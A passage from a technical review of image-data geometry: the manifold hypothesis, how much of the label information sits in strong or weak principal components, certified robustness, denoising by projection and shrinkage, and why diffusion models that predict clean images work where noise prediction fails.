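The definition depends on the noise level t, as it should, because more directions are detectable when there is less noise. For the Gaussian cloud with variances λᵢ = 1/i², the average effective dimension is the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + t), which is about 15 for t = 10⁻², 153 for t = 10⁻⁴ and 1,256 for t = 10⁻⁶. A rise in effective dimension at small t is therefore not evidence for or against a manifold. But the cloud's effective dimension is nearly the same around every point.

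Guth and colleagues found that photographs do not all lie on a low-dimensional manifold. They trained a network to remove noise and estimate how probable an image is, using greyscale ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, which have an ambient dimension of 4,096. Across noise variances from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², with pixel values between 0 and 1, almost every effective dimension from near zero to near 4,096 occurs around some image. Neighbourhoods are low-dimensional around pictures of a small object on a blank background, even at fine scales, and nearly full-dimensional around pictures full of dense texture, even at fairly coarse scales.

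Guth and colleagues use the same model to estimate that there are about 10^5,180 distinguishable ImageNet pictures of this size, a tiny fraction of the 10^9,860 possible greyscale pictures. The probability densities of the most and least probable test images differ by a factor of about 10^14,000, but the least probable images still turn up because there are vastly more of them.

Pixel values have only 256 levels, so noise with a variance below about 10⁻⁵ is finer than the data can resolve. Results in the lower half of that range of noise levels therefore reflect the model more than the photographs, and at the smallest noise levels the model reaches the full 4,096 dimensions by construction. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images, and the networks assigned nearly the same probabilities, so the results do not depend on which photographs were used for training.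 However, Guth and colleagues acknowledge that both networks could share a bias.

Still, the wide spread at variances between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² is hard to reconcile with a single manifold of fixed dimension, or with one manifold per class. A supporter of the manifold hypothesis could answer that it was only meant as an approximation. Buchanan and colleagues, who present the search for low-dimensional structure as the common aim of nearly all learning methods, use a model that lets each image deviate slightly from its surface. Such small deviations can explain the simple pictures, but for a heavily textured picture they would have to fill nearly all 4,096 dimensions.

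Guth and colleagues add that the dimensions they measure are too high to explain how networks learn from so few images. They suspect that the set of photographs has other regularities not yet described.

Their model also conflicts with the idea that images lie on disconnected manifolds. In it, lowering an image's contrast makes the image more probable, and changing its brightness barely affects its probability. Any two images are therefore connected by a high-probability path that fades the first to plain grey and then fades in the second. This seems right for photographs, since a faded photograph is still a photograph. But faded images are rare in datasets, so the classes can look separate in a sample even if the underlying set is connected.

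*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) also uses diffusion models to estimate the dimension around each image. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) proves that the local dimension is a lower bound on the loss that diffusion models minimise in training, so the loss can serve as an estimate. The definition above makes this plausible. If the model predicts the noise instead of the clean image, with the noise scaled to variance 1, its squared error is ‖x − x̂‖²/t. The best possible model would have an average error equal to the effective dimension, and a real model does somewhat worse. Any weakness in the trained network affects these estimates, but they do not depend on finding close neighbours in a sample of photographs.

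All these methods need test cases with known answers. Koulakis and Seibold (2026) built several in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*. One is based on dSprites, a set of 64 × 64 pixel pictures of a square, an ellipse and a heart that vary in size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The pictures of each shape lie on a four-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional space. Because they form a dense, regular grid, Koulakis and Seibold can compute almost exactly how sharply the manifold bends. They think the geometry of real photographs can be measured only coarsely.

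They also cite a theorem on how quickly locating a manifold gets harder as its dimension grows. When n noisy samples come from a smooth d-dimensional manifold, the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve in locating it shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving that error takes 8 times as many samples when d is 4 and more than 16,000 times as many when d is 26, the estimate for CIFAR-10.

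## Do the dominant directions hold the information a classifier needs?

The dominant directions hold much of the information a classifier needs, but far from all of it. A strong direction usually helps a classifier more than a weak one, but there are thousands of weak directions, and a classifier that uses them together can identify objects almost as well. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on the 2,560 weakest principal components, which hold about 2% of the variance, classifies 85% of test images correctly. Handwriting appears to be different, because networks trained on its weak directions can hardly read it.

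### Variance and class

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the pixels but not the labels. *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems* (2025) points out that PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that separate the classes.

Suppose each image consists of two numbers: its overall brightness, which has a standard deviation of 10, and the strength of a faint stripe, which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Brightness holds 100/101, or 99%, of the variance, but a classifier that uses only brightness is right half the time. A classifier that uses only the stripe, which holds the other 1%, is always right.

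Real images could be like this, or their classes could differ mainly in the strongest directions. Researchers find out by removing directions:

1. Compute the principal components of the training images.
2. Choose a set of components, such as the strongest 16 or the weakest 1,024.
3. Project every training and test image onto these components, and turn the result back into a picture of the original size.
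4. Train a new network on the projected training images, and measure its accuracy on the projected test images.

Because the network trains on the projected pictures, it can adapt to whatever they still contain. Its accuracy is a lower limit on how much class information the pictures hold, since a better network might extract more. The experiments below mostly use small networks, so the accuracies are only useful for comparing subspaces.

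### Tiny ImageNet

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested this on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network. With images projected onto the top subspace, which holds 90% of the pixel variance, the network reached 45% test accuracy. With a bottom subspace holding only 20% of the variance, it reached 55%. Guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5%. They conclude that the features best for rebuilding an image are the least informative for recognising it.

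The two subspaces have very different numbers of directions, however. The average image holds about 72% of the energy, going by the channel means and standard deviations that training code commonly uses for Tiny ImageNet. Converting the counts from Zeno and colleagues as for CIFAR-10 then suggests that roughly 500 directions hold 90% of the variance. The bottom subspace, with 20% of the variance, has roughly 12,100 of the 12,288 directions. About 300 directions are in both subspaces, so the percentages add up to more than 100. If Balestriero and LeCun did not centre the images, the imbalance is even larger.

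The bottom subspace is therefore nearly the whole space, missing only the 170 or so strongest patterns. Pictures projected onto it lose their overall brightness and broad shading but keep their edges, while pictures projected onto the top subspace are blurred. The experiment shows that a ResNet-9 classifies pictures better without the broadest patterns than without fine detail, but not that a single weak direction is more useful than a single strong one.

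### Measuring alignment without training a network

Balestriero and LeCun also propose a formula for how well the strong directions match the classes. Let S be a table with one row and one column per image, with a 1 where two images have the same class and a 0 elsewhere. Let uᵢ be the i-th column of U in the singular value decomposition, which lists every image's weight on direction i, scaled to total length one. Then

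alignment(k) = (‖Su₁‖² + … + ‖Suₖ‖²) / (sum of all ‖Suᵢ‖²)

Multiplying uᵢ by S replaces each image's weight with the sum of the weights in its class. If the images are centred and every class has the same average weight on a direction, these sums are all zero and the direction adds nothing to the measure. A direction adds a lot if the class averages are far apart compared with the spread of the weights on that direction. The measure rises from 0 to 1 as k grows, and a fast rise means most of the separation between classes is along the strongest directions.

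The formula comes from a linear model that rebuilds images from their top k principal components. Alignment(k) measures how much of the squared error in predicting the labels a linear classifier can remove using only an image's coordinates along those k components.

For images without a background, the alignment is high even when k is only 20% of the number of pixel values. It is lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. For Tiny ImageNet it rises linearly with k, so it reaches 1 only when k equals the total number of directions. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution all make reconstruction less aligned with recognition.

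The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because randomly assigned labels would also produce one. Every column uᵢ has length one, so chance differences between classes would contribute equally to each on average. Tiny ImageNet has 12,288 directions and only 500 images per class, so these contributions could add up to far more than the real ones. The measure also misses any class difference that leaves the averages equal, such as when trucks appear dark against a bright background as often as the reverse. The results from trained networks are more convincing.

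### CIFAR-10 gives both answers

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert ran the test on CIFAR-10 with a network of eight convolutional layers:

| Components kept | Number of directions | Share of variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 16 | 72% | 43% |
| 1–512 | 512 | 98% | 91% |
| 513–3,072 | 2,560 | 2% | 85% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 2,576 | 74% | 86% |
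| All | 3,072 | 100% | 94% |

The weak directions give a classifier much more accuracy for the variance they hold. The weakest directions, which together hold 2% of the variance, give 85% accuracy, while the strongest, which hold 72%, give 43%. But the strong directions give more accuracy for their number, since the first 512 give 91% and the last 1,024 give 39%.

With only the first 16 components, the network classified at least 99% of the training images correctly but reached only 43% test accuracy. Sixteen numbers per image were enough for it to tell 50,000 pictures apart and memorise their labels, though the pattern it found mostly did not carry over to new pictures. Adding those 16 components to the weakest 2,560 raised test accuracy by only one point.

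### Nearly every band is useful

Ramesh and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion to Balestriero and LeCun. They split the principal components of CIFAR-10 into bands with equal numbers of directions and trained a 16-layer network on each band. Accuracy was highest for the strongest band and fell towards the weakest, where it was still 20%, twice the accuracy of guessing.

The decomposition takes too much computation for full-size ImageNet photographs, so the experiments used sine waves grouped by frequency instead. Every band gave more than 60% accuracy. The band from 30 to 45 cycles per image gave more than 65%, although people cannot recognise anything in the filtered pictures. That band has about 3,500 waves per colour channel, five times as many as the band from 0 to 15, which helps to explain why the accuracy hardly drops.

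Ramesh and colleagues found the same redundancy in other tasks. Networks could estimate depth, motion or the type of object at each pixel from randomly chosen frequency bands that held less than 20% of the power, with only a modest loss of accuracy. They also estimated the camera noise in M3ED, a set of driving and outdoor scenes. It was smaller than the signal even in the weakest directions, so those directions contain more than noise.

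They also estimated how much information about the labels different bands share. Most of the information was either present in both bands or available only from the two together. Very little was unique to one band, except in the case of the strongest band. The estimate treats both pixels and labels as Gaussian, which is a crude approximation for ten categories, so the results from trained networks are better evidence.

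Ramesh and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Balestriero and LeCun to how each study matches the head and tail subspaces. If the tail must hold as much variance as the head, it needs nearly all the directions. In CIFAR-10, the first 16 components hold 72% of the variance, so splitting the variance in half puts fewer than 16 directions on one side and more than 3,056 on the other.

The studies also used different datasets and networks, but those differences are not needed to explain the conflict. Prach and Lampert's table covers a single dataset and network, yet it can be read to support both conclusions. A strong direction usually helps a classifier more than a weak one, but the same amount of variance usually helps more when it comes from weak directions, because it is spread over far more of them.

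### What a trained network uses

A subspace can hold information that an ordinary network doesn't rely on. Ramesh and colleagues trained networks on complete images and then filtered only the test images. When they removed all frequencies below 30 on ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing. Networks trained on the filtered images do far better, so the remaining frequencies do hold useful information. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks mostly use the strong directions.

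That conclusion is plausible but hard to prove this way. A photograph without its low frequencies is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network could fail on it even if it normally makes some use of high frequencies. CIFAR-10 networks reach 94% accuracy with the weakest components and 91% without them, which suggests that they use these components a little.

### Why faint patterns make a classifier easy to fool

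An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. A classifier that relies on directions with tiny variance is easy to fool this way, because a tiny change is enough to overwrite the information it uses. In the cat and dog example, reversing the stripe takes a change of 2, while brightness normally varies by 10.

Prach and Lampert measured this with networks whose output can never move farther than their input does. If the top score of such a network exceeds the second-highest by more than about 0.2, no change to the image of length 0.14 or less can alter the prediction. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a lead that large. A change of length 0.14, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by less than one of the 256 brightness levels.

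| Components kept | Certified accuracy, training images | Certified accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 64% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 65% | 35% |
| 1–512 | 89% | 61% |
| All | 93% | 62% |

Adding the weakest 2,560 components to the first 16 raises ordinary accuracy from 43% to 86%, but certified test accuracy by only four points. Adding components 17 to 512 instead raises certified accuracy by 30 points. So most of what a robust classifier learns that generalizes to new images comes from these middle directions, which hold about 26% of the variance.

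Certified accuracy was 0% when only the weakest 1,024 components were used, even on training images. A rough calculation shows why. The total variance of CIFAR-10 is about 190 per image, and these components hold 0.02% of it, or about 0.04, so a typical image's part in these directions has length 0.2. Two typical images are then about 0.28 apart, and the point halfway between them is 0.14 from each. If the images belong to different classes, no classifier can label both correctly under every change of that size.

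The same calculation does not rule out robust classification with components 513 to 3,072. Typical images are about 2.8 apart in these components, and half that distance is ten times the allowed change. Yet certified accuracy was only 9% on training images. The patterns that separate the classes are therefore probably much smaller than the overall differences between images, and a network with limited sensitivity cannot amplify them.

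Prach and Lampert also prove that this kind of problem can be impossible to fix with a realistic amount of data. In their construction, each example has many large features, each +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny feature whose sign is the label. The label is also a fixed function of the large features, but the learner does not know which function.

With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million possible combinations. A classifier that uses the tiny feature is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change. The large features also determine the label, so a robust classifier exists, but learning it would require seeing almost every combination. The training examples cover at most 1.2% of them, and no method can do better than guessing on the rest, so average robust accuracy is at most about 51%.

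CIFAR-10 is not this extreme, since robust networks do learn something from it. But when Prach and Lampert changed only the training loss, the same network design reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy with no certified accuracy, or 76.8% ordinary accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy.

### Training a network to rebuild pixels

These results matter for autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. Researchers often train them on unlabelled images, then reuse the compressed version for recognition. An autoencoder trained to minimise squared pixel error learns faint patterns late and may not keep them, because they carry little energy and so add little to the error when missing.

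Balestriero and LeCun show that pixel error is a poor predictor of recognition accuracy. They trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, one only to reconstruct the images and the other to reconstruct and classify them. Both kinds had nearly the same reconstruction error on training and test images, but for a given error, classification accuracy could range from 50% to almost 90%.

Hiding parts of the input image can help an autoencoder learn features that are useful for classification. Balestriero and LeCun report that it raises accuracy on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. In their linear analysis, though, the best patch size depends on the dataset, and hiding patches can make the features less useful when the strong directions already match the classes. They also prove that adding random Gaussian noise to the input does not help a linear autoencoder, because the noise adds equal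 variance in every direction and so does not change which directions have the most variance.

*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) explains why hiding pixels changes what a linear model learns. The model has to predict each hidden pixel from the visible ones, so it learns from correlations between pixels, not from each pixel's own variance. The paper proves that in a setting with uneven noise, the top principal component's overlap with the underlying signal can fall to zero as the data grow, even though masked reconstruction recovers the signal. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) shows that, in a linear model, hiding patches is equivalent to ordinary reconstruction plus a penalty that depends on the data.

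*From Pixels to Components* (2025) hides a random set of principal components instead of patches and trains a network to predict them from the rest. The hidden components hold a fixed share of the variance. Across images, the weights on different principal components are uncorrelated, so a linear model could do no better than predict the average. To do better, the network has to learn nonlinear relationships between the components, which the singular values do not describe.

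### Handwriting

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, repeated the test with six collections of handwritten lines in five languages, from medieval German to modern English. They scaled each line to 64 × 1,024 grey pixels, so d is 65,536. For each share of variance from 5% to 90%, they chose two sets of directions that hold that share, one made up of the strongest directions and the other of the weakest. They trained a small recurrent network to transcribe the lines projected onto each set.

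With the strong directions, the error rate approached that of complete images once those directions held more than a small share of the variance. With the weak directions, the network got almost every character wrong at every share, even at 90%. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza call this the inverse of what happens with photographs. Their explanation is that a handwritten line is almost entirely ink and paper, so the strokes are the largest differences between images.

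This fits the exception that Balestriero and LeCun found for images without a background. Lighting and scenery account for much of the variance in photographs, but a scanned page has little of either.

The weak directions may have failed partly because the sample was small. IAM, the English collection, has only about 13,000 lines, far fewer than the 65,536 pixels in each line. Its weakest directions combine quirks of the training lines and could miss most of the fine detail in a new line. The transcription network was also much simpler than the ones in the photograph experiments. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza have 12.5 million synthetic lines, and computing the components from a few hundred thousand of them would test whether sample size was a cause.

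Their results with larger networks support the idea that strong pixel patterns matter for reading. They pretrained the same network with six methods on unlabelled or partly labelled lines of text, froze it, and trained a small transcriber on its output. The two methods that rebuild hidden pixels had average character error rates of 5.5% and 8.7%, while the other four ranged from 10.6% to 19.2%. Each result comes from a single run with one network size, and all six collections use the Latin alphabet.

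### What an energy share says about recognition

An energy share depends only on the pixels, so it is the same for every classification task. One direction is probably enough to tell bright photographs from dark ones, but telling cats from dogs takes many more, and telling a hundred classes apart takes even more.

When the retained components hold a high share of the variance, the average pixel error is small, so a classifier whose output barely reacts to small changes loses little accuracy. The first 512 components of CIFAR-10 leave out 2% of the variance, and certified accuracy with them is 61%, compared with 62% for complete images. Ordinary networks can use the missing 2%, and they lose three percentage points of accuracy without it.

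Based on Prach and Lampert's table, an ordinary network trained on the 230 directions that hold 99% of CIFAR-10's energy should score between 43% and 91%, and knowing the energy share does not narrow that range.

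## How does low rank help a model that removes noise?

Random noise spreads evenly over all directions in pixel space, while photographs have nearly all their energy in a few. A denoiser can therefore remove most of the noise by ignoring the directions where photographs have little energy. This helps a lot when the noise is strong, but not when it is fainter than the image detail in those directions. The same imbalance helps explain why some diffusion models work only if they predict the clean image instead of the noise.

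### Cutting off directions

Suppose someone adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every pixel value of an image. Turning the axes does not change this kind of noise, so it has an average energy of s² along every direction and d·s² in total. Projecting the noisy image onto r singular vectors keeps r·s² of the noise and loses the energy that the image had in the other directions. These two errors are at right angles to each other, so their energies add up:

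average squared error = r·s² + average image energy in the discarded directions

For CIFAR-10 with pixel values between 0 and 1, the channel totals given earlier put the energy of an average image at 0.862 × 1,024, or about 883. The energy shares that Zeno and colleagues published then give these average squared errors per image:

| Noise s | No denoising | r = 25 | r = 230 | r = 922 | Wiener filter, at most |
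|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 44.1 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 30.7 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 768 | 50.4 | 66.3 | 231 | 36 |

At s = 0.1, keeping 25 directions gives a larger error than leaving the noisy image unchanged, because the discarded 5% of the image's energy is 44, which is more than the energy of the noise. Keeping 230 directions cuts the error to about a third. Keeping 922 removes less noise but loses less of the image, so the error is nearly the same as with 230.

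A direction is worth keeping if the images have more energy along it than the noise does. The average energy per image along direction i is λᵢ = σᵢ²/N, so the best cut keeps every direction with λᵢ > s². For CIFAR-10, λᵢ averages 34 over the first 25 directions, 0.17 over the next 205, 0.011 over the next 692 and 0.0004 over the rest. With s² = 0.01, the cut falls within the group of 692. Interpolating between the published shares gives a cut near 460 directions and a total squared error of about 7.4 per image. The typical error per pixel value is then 0.049, about half of what it was before denoising.

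So the right number of directions depends on the noise. At s = 0.5, 25 directions are better than 230. At s = 0.02, even 922 are too few, and leaving the image alone is slightly better than projecting it.

### Shrinking instead of cutting

Cutting treats a direction as all image or all noise, although most of the middle directions contain some of each. A better denoiser multiplies the weight on each direction by a factor c between 0 and 1. The average error on direction i is then (1 − c)²λᵢ from shrinking the image plus c²s² from the remaining noise. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

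c = λᵢ / (λᵢ + s²)

and an error of λᵢs²/(λᵢ + s²). This is the Wiener filter. It leaves the strong directions almost unchanged, nearly erases the weak ones and halves any direction where image and noise have equal energy.

The last column of the table gives an upper limit on the error because it assumes that energy is spread evenly within each band of directions, and any unevenness lowers the error. At s = 0.1, the interpolation used above gives an error of about 6, compared with 7.4 for the best cut. Shrinking is only modestly better than cutting, but the filter doesn't require choosing r and never does worse than leaving the image alone.

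Dividing the Wiener error by s² gives the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + s²), which is the effective dimension described earlier for a Gaussian cloud. Based on the table, this dimension is at most about 140 for CIFAR-10 at s = 0.5, 670 at s = 0.1 and 2,000 at s = 0.02.

The Wiener filter has the lowest average error of any linear denoiser, and if the images were Gaussian, it would have the lowest of any denoiser. But photographs are not Gaussian, and their main directions depend on the edges in each picture. Nonlinear denoisers can adapt to each picture, while the Wiener filter uses the same directions for all of them.

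### A network that projects by itself

Nobody tells a neural network which directions hold the images. Zeno and colleagues prove that a small network can find the projection by itself, at least under idealised conditions. Their network has one hidden layer and a direct linear connection from input to output:

f(y) = Σₖ aₖ [wₖ·y + bₖ]₊ + V y + c

Here y is the noisy image, and [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit k reads the input along wₖ and writes to the output along aₖ.

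The network trains on several noisy copies of each clean image. If the noise is low enough that copies of different images do not mix, many networks map every copy exactly to its clean image. Training with a very small penalty on the squared weights then selects the one with the smallest representation cost, ½ Σ(‖aₖ‖² + ‖wₖ‖²). The penalty does not include the biases, the linear connection V or the constant c. Doubling wₖ and halving aₖ does not change what a unit computes, so the total is smallest when both have the same length, and the unit then adds ‖aₖ‖·‖wₖ‖ to it.

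Theorem 2 of the paper concerns training images that lie in a flat subspace S. Let P be the projection onto S, and require the network to return the clean image for every input within a distance ρ of it. Then any network with the lowest representation cost satisfies

f(y) = P f(P y) for every input y

The network discards the part of the input outside S, and its output always lies in S. If S has r dimensions, only r·s² of the noise energy can affect the output.

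The proof takes any network that fits the data and makes it cheaper in two steps:

1. Project the output. The clean images lie in S, so P f(y) still fits them. Every aₖ becomes P aₖ, which is shorter unless aₖ was already in S.
2. Project the input. Projecting never moves a point farther from an image in S, so f(P y) still fits too. Every wₖ becomes P wₖ, which is again shorter unless it was already in S.

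The argument still holds with the linear connection V, even though V is not penalized. The network has to be constant near each clean image, so V must exactly cancel the hidden units that are active there. If V had a component outside S, some aₖ or wₖ would need one too, and the network would not have the smallest possible penalty.

The theorem is less informative about new images than it may seem. If a denoiser assumes that the training images are the only possible images, its best estimate is an average of them, with weights proportional to exp(−‖y − xₙ‖²/2s²). The part of y outside S adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it cancels. This denoiser therefore also satisfies f(y) = P f(P y), yet at low noise it returns the nearest training image.

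The least-norm network differs from this memorising denoiser inside S. If the training images lie on a single line, the network's output is constant near each image and changes steadily in between. When each data point is a single pixel value, Zeno and colleagues prove that the network has a lower error on new data than the memorising denoiser if the noise is small enough. They also trained a network on 100 MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and it had the lower error whenever the noise had a standard deviation below about 5.

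### Do real images meet the conditions?

The CIFAR-10 photographs almost certainly span all 3,072 dimensions, so the smallest subspace that contains them is the whole space. P is then the identity, and the theorem reduces to f(y) = f(y). The theorem requires the images to lie exactly in the subspace, so being approximately low rank is not enough.

An approximate version of the theorem should hold when the leftover energy is small compared with the noise. At s = 0.1, about 460 of CIFAR-10's directions contain more image variation than noise, so treating the other 85% as empty is reasonable. At s = 0.02, well over 900 do. The subspace assumption therefore becomes less accurate as the noise falls, but the theorem applies only when the noise is low.

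Zeno and colleagues count s = 0.1 as low noise for BSD68, a common denoising benchmark. At that level the noise has a length of about 40, and the two closest images are about 97 apart, so their noisy copies stay separate. For CIFAR-10 the noise would have a length of 5.5, and noisy copies of two photographs could overlap if the photographs were less than twice that length, or 11, apart. Two CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 20 apart, but the 50,000 photographs probably include some pairs closer than 11.

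Zeno and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They assume that the network fits a full ball around each image, although in practice there are usually far fewer than d noisy copies per image. They study fully connected networks with one hidden layer, while practical denoisers are deep and usually convolutional. They also assume an explicit penalty on the weights, which not everyone uses in training.

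### Linear denoisers and double descent

The assumption about full balls matters more than it may appear. Without it, a denoiser can learn to use noise from outside the subspace, as linear denoisers show. Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia (2023), in *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift*, study a matrix W that turns a noisy image into a clean one. The clean training images lie exactly in a subspace of fixed dimension r, and each has one noisy copy. W is the matrix with the lowest squared training error, or the smallest such matrix if several are equally good. With the clean images as the columns of X and the noise as the columns of A, the solution is

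W = X (X + A)⁺

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that have none.

The columns of X lie in S, so every output of W does too, which is one half of Theorem 2. The other half fails because W still responds to the part of the input outside S. With one noisy copy per image, the noise outside S is correlated by chance with the images in the training data. Least squares fits this correlation, which does not recur in new data.

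For Gaussian images, a standard result on least squares shows how much this costs. With more training images than pixel values, the expected test error is the Wiener error multiplied by

(N − 1) / (N − d − 1)

For images of CIFAR-10's size (d = 3,072), the factor is 1.07 for 50,000 images, 4.3 for 4,000 and 115 for 3,100. Below N = d, many matrices fit the training data perfectly. The smallest of them becomes less sensitive to noise as N drops further below d, which lowers the error. The error therefore falls, rises to a peak near N = d and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

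Kausik and colleagues derive formulas for the test error when N and d grow in proportion, and find double descent even when the test images come from a different distribution within the same subspace. In their experiments on data resembling real data, the formulas match the measured error to within 1%. Near the peak in test error, adding training images can make a denoiser worse.

The factor depends on d, not r, so the peak remains even when the rank is low. Low rank helps only if the learner uses it, for example by first finding S from the clean images and projecting the noisy ones onto it. The factor then becomes (N − 1)/(N − r − 1), which for r = 230 and 4,000 images is 1.06 instead of 4.3.

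Like Zeno and colleagues, Kausik and colleagues require data of exactly low rank, and they point out that real data only approximately meet this condition. They also assume that the r singular values are similar in size, but in CIFAR-10 the average energy per direction is about 200 times higher in the first 25 directions than in the next 205. When there are fewer images than pixel values per image, their formula gives a non-trivial error only if the average energy per image shrinks as the training set grows.

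### Predicting the image or the noise

A diffusion model starts from pure noise, and in one common version the noisy picture at time t is

z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

where x is a clean image, ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and t runs from 0 to 1. The network can predict x, or ε, or the velocity v = x − ε, which is the direction in which z moves. Since z is known, any one of these determines the other two, so the choice looks like a matter of convenience. Most diffusion models predict the noise or the velocity.

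Li and He (2025) show in *Back to Basics* that the choice of prediction target can determine whether the model works at all. They used a plain transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes each as a list of numbers, here 768 long. All three targets gave good pictures with patches of 4 × 4 pixels (48 values), but only clean-image prediction did with patches of 16 × 16 pixels (768 values).

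*One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) reports the same contrast for a model that generates a picture in one step. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) compares clean-image prediction with predicting the average velocity over a stretch of time, which is also a mixture of image and noise. The table gives Fréchet inception distances (FID), where lower is better:

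| Model | Picture width | Values per patch | Predicts image | Predicts noise | Predicts velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and He | 64 | 48 | 3.55 | 3.63 | 3.46 |
| Li and He | 256 | 768 | 8.62 | 372 | 96.5 |
| Pixel Mean Flows | 64 | 48 | 3.80 | – | 3.82 |
| Pixel Mean Flows | 256 | 768 | 9.56 | – | 165 |

Counting dimensions explains much of this. The last layer of such a network is a linear map from its 768 numbers per patch to the pixel values, so at a given patch size its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions. Noise has equal energy in every direction. For patches of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, at least three quarters of that energy therefore lies outside the subspace, and the network cannot reproduce it however long it trains. Clean patches fit easily, since about 26 components are enough for 99% of the variance in the face patches that Jadhav and colleagues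 analysed.

For patches of 768 values, the count alone does not rule out noise prediction, because the network has exactly as many numbers as the patch. Li and He suggest that this is not enough in practice, since the network must also keep track of other information, such as each patch's position. In their toy experiment, they placed two-dimensional data in a space of D dimensions and trained a network with 256 units per layer. Noise and velocity prediction already struggled at D = 16, far below 256, and failed completely at D = 512, while clean-image prediction worked throughout.

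Li and He also tested other explanations. They measured the training error in three different spaces, which changes how much weight each noise level gets, but noise and velocity prediction failed in all three. Changing the typical amount of noise in training did not fix them either. Picture size and patch size change together in the table, so either could be responsible, but only D changes in the toy experiment. With clean-image prediction, Li and He also went up to 12,288 values per patch while keeping 768 numbers per patch inside the network, and the FID rose only from 4.37 to 4.82.

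Some models predict noise successfully. Jadhav and colleagues first replace each patch with its weights on 2 to 26 principal components, so their network, which uses 512 numbers per patch, predicts noise with at most 26 dimensions per patch. Li and He note that older pixel models built from dense convolutions can also predict noise. These models use many more numbers per pixel and often have shortcuts that carry the input directly to later layers.

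A concentrated spectrum would be enough to explain Li and He's results, which they present as a consequence of the manifold hypothesis. The data in the toy experiment lie in a flat plane, and the argument about the last layer involves only flat subspaces. Gaussian patches with the same covariance as real ones would probably produce the same failure, even though they don't lie on a curved surface. Training the three versions on such patches would be an easy test.

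### Narrowing the input

Li and He then narrowed the network's input by using one linear layer to compress each 768-value patch to d′ numbers and another to expand it again before it enters the transformer. Values of d′ from 32 to 512 improved image quality, lowering FID by up to 1.3 points, and even d′ = 16 did not cause a collapse.

This arrangement resembles Theorem 2. The compression projects the noisy input, like the inner P in f(y) = P f(P y), and predicting clean images keeps the output close to the directions in which images vary most, like the outer P. Unlike in Theorem 2, Li and He choose the number of dimensions by hand, and the model learns the directions in training.

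Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, give a theoretical reason why a narrow input can be enough even for curved data. They assume that clean patches lie exactly on a smooth m-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space. They prove that a linear projection onto 2m + 1 dimensions, followed by a polynomial of degree K, can approximate the best possible denoiser with a squared error of at most

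C · K^(−2q)

The number q measures how smooth the denoiser is and can be as large as one likes, but the constant C depends on q, the noise level and the curvature of the manifold.

The number 2m + 1 comes from the requirement that a projection keep different points of the manifold distinct. Two points merge when the projection collapses the line joining them to a single point. The directions of these lines form a set of only 2m dimensions, so some projection onto 2m + 1 dimensions collapses none of them.

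If m were 20, a polynomial of degree 4 in 41 variables would have about 149,000 coefficients for each output value, compared with 14.7 billion for a polynomial of the same degree in all 768 pixel values of a patch.

That error bound applies to inputs on the manifold scaled by t, but a denoiser's inputs are noisy and lie off it. Roheda and colleagues bound the additional error from compressing such inputs. In the worst case, this error grows in proportion to D − m, so it depends on the ambient dimension again. It vanishes towards the end of sampling, when little noise is left. Their theorem also assumes that the data lie exactly on a manifold, while they describe real images as lying near one.

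In their test on a one-dimensional spiral, they raised D from 2 to 512. With noise or velocity prediction, the average distance between generated points and the spiral grew by a factor of ten to more than a thousand, but with clean-image prediction it stayed within about three times its value at D = 2.

Roheda and colleagues also built an image generator that multiplies learned combinations of its inputs, as a polynomial does, in place of the transformer's usual operations. At the largest size, its FID on 256 × 256 pictures is 1.48, compared with 1.82 for Li and He's model. At the smallest size, the figures are 3.41 and 3.66. These results are weak evidence for the theorem, because the experiment varies the type of network and not the dimension of the data. Roheda and colleagues also trained for longer, with 800 passes through the data compared with at most 600 for Li and He. Li and He found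 that going from 200 to 600 passes lowered the FID of their smallest model from 4.37 to 3.66, so longer training could account for part of the gap between the smallest models.

### Sampling steps and sample size

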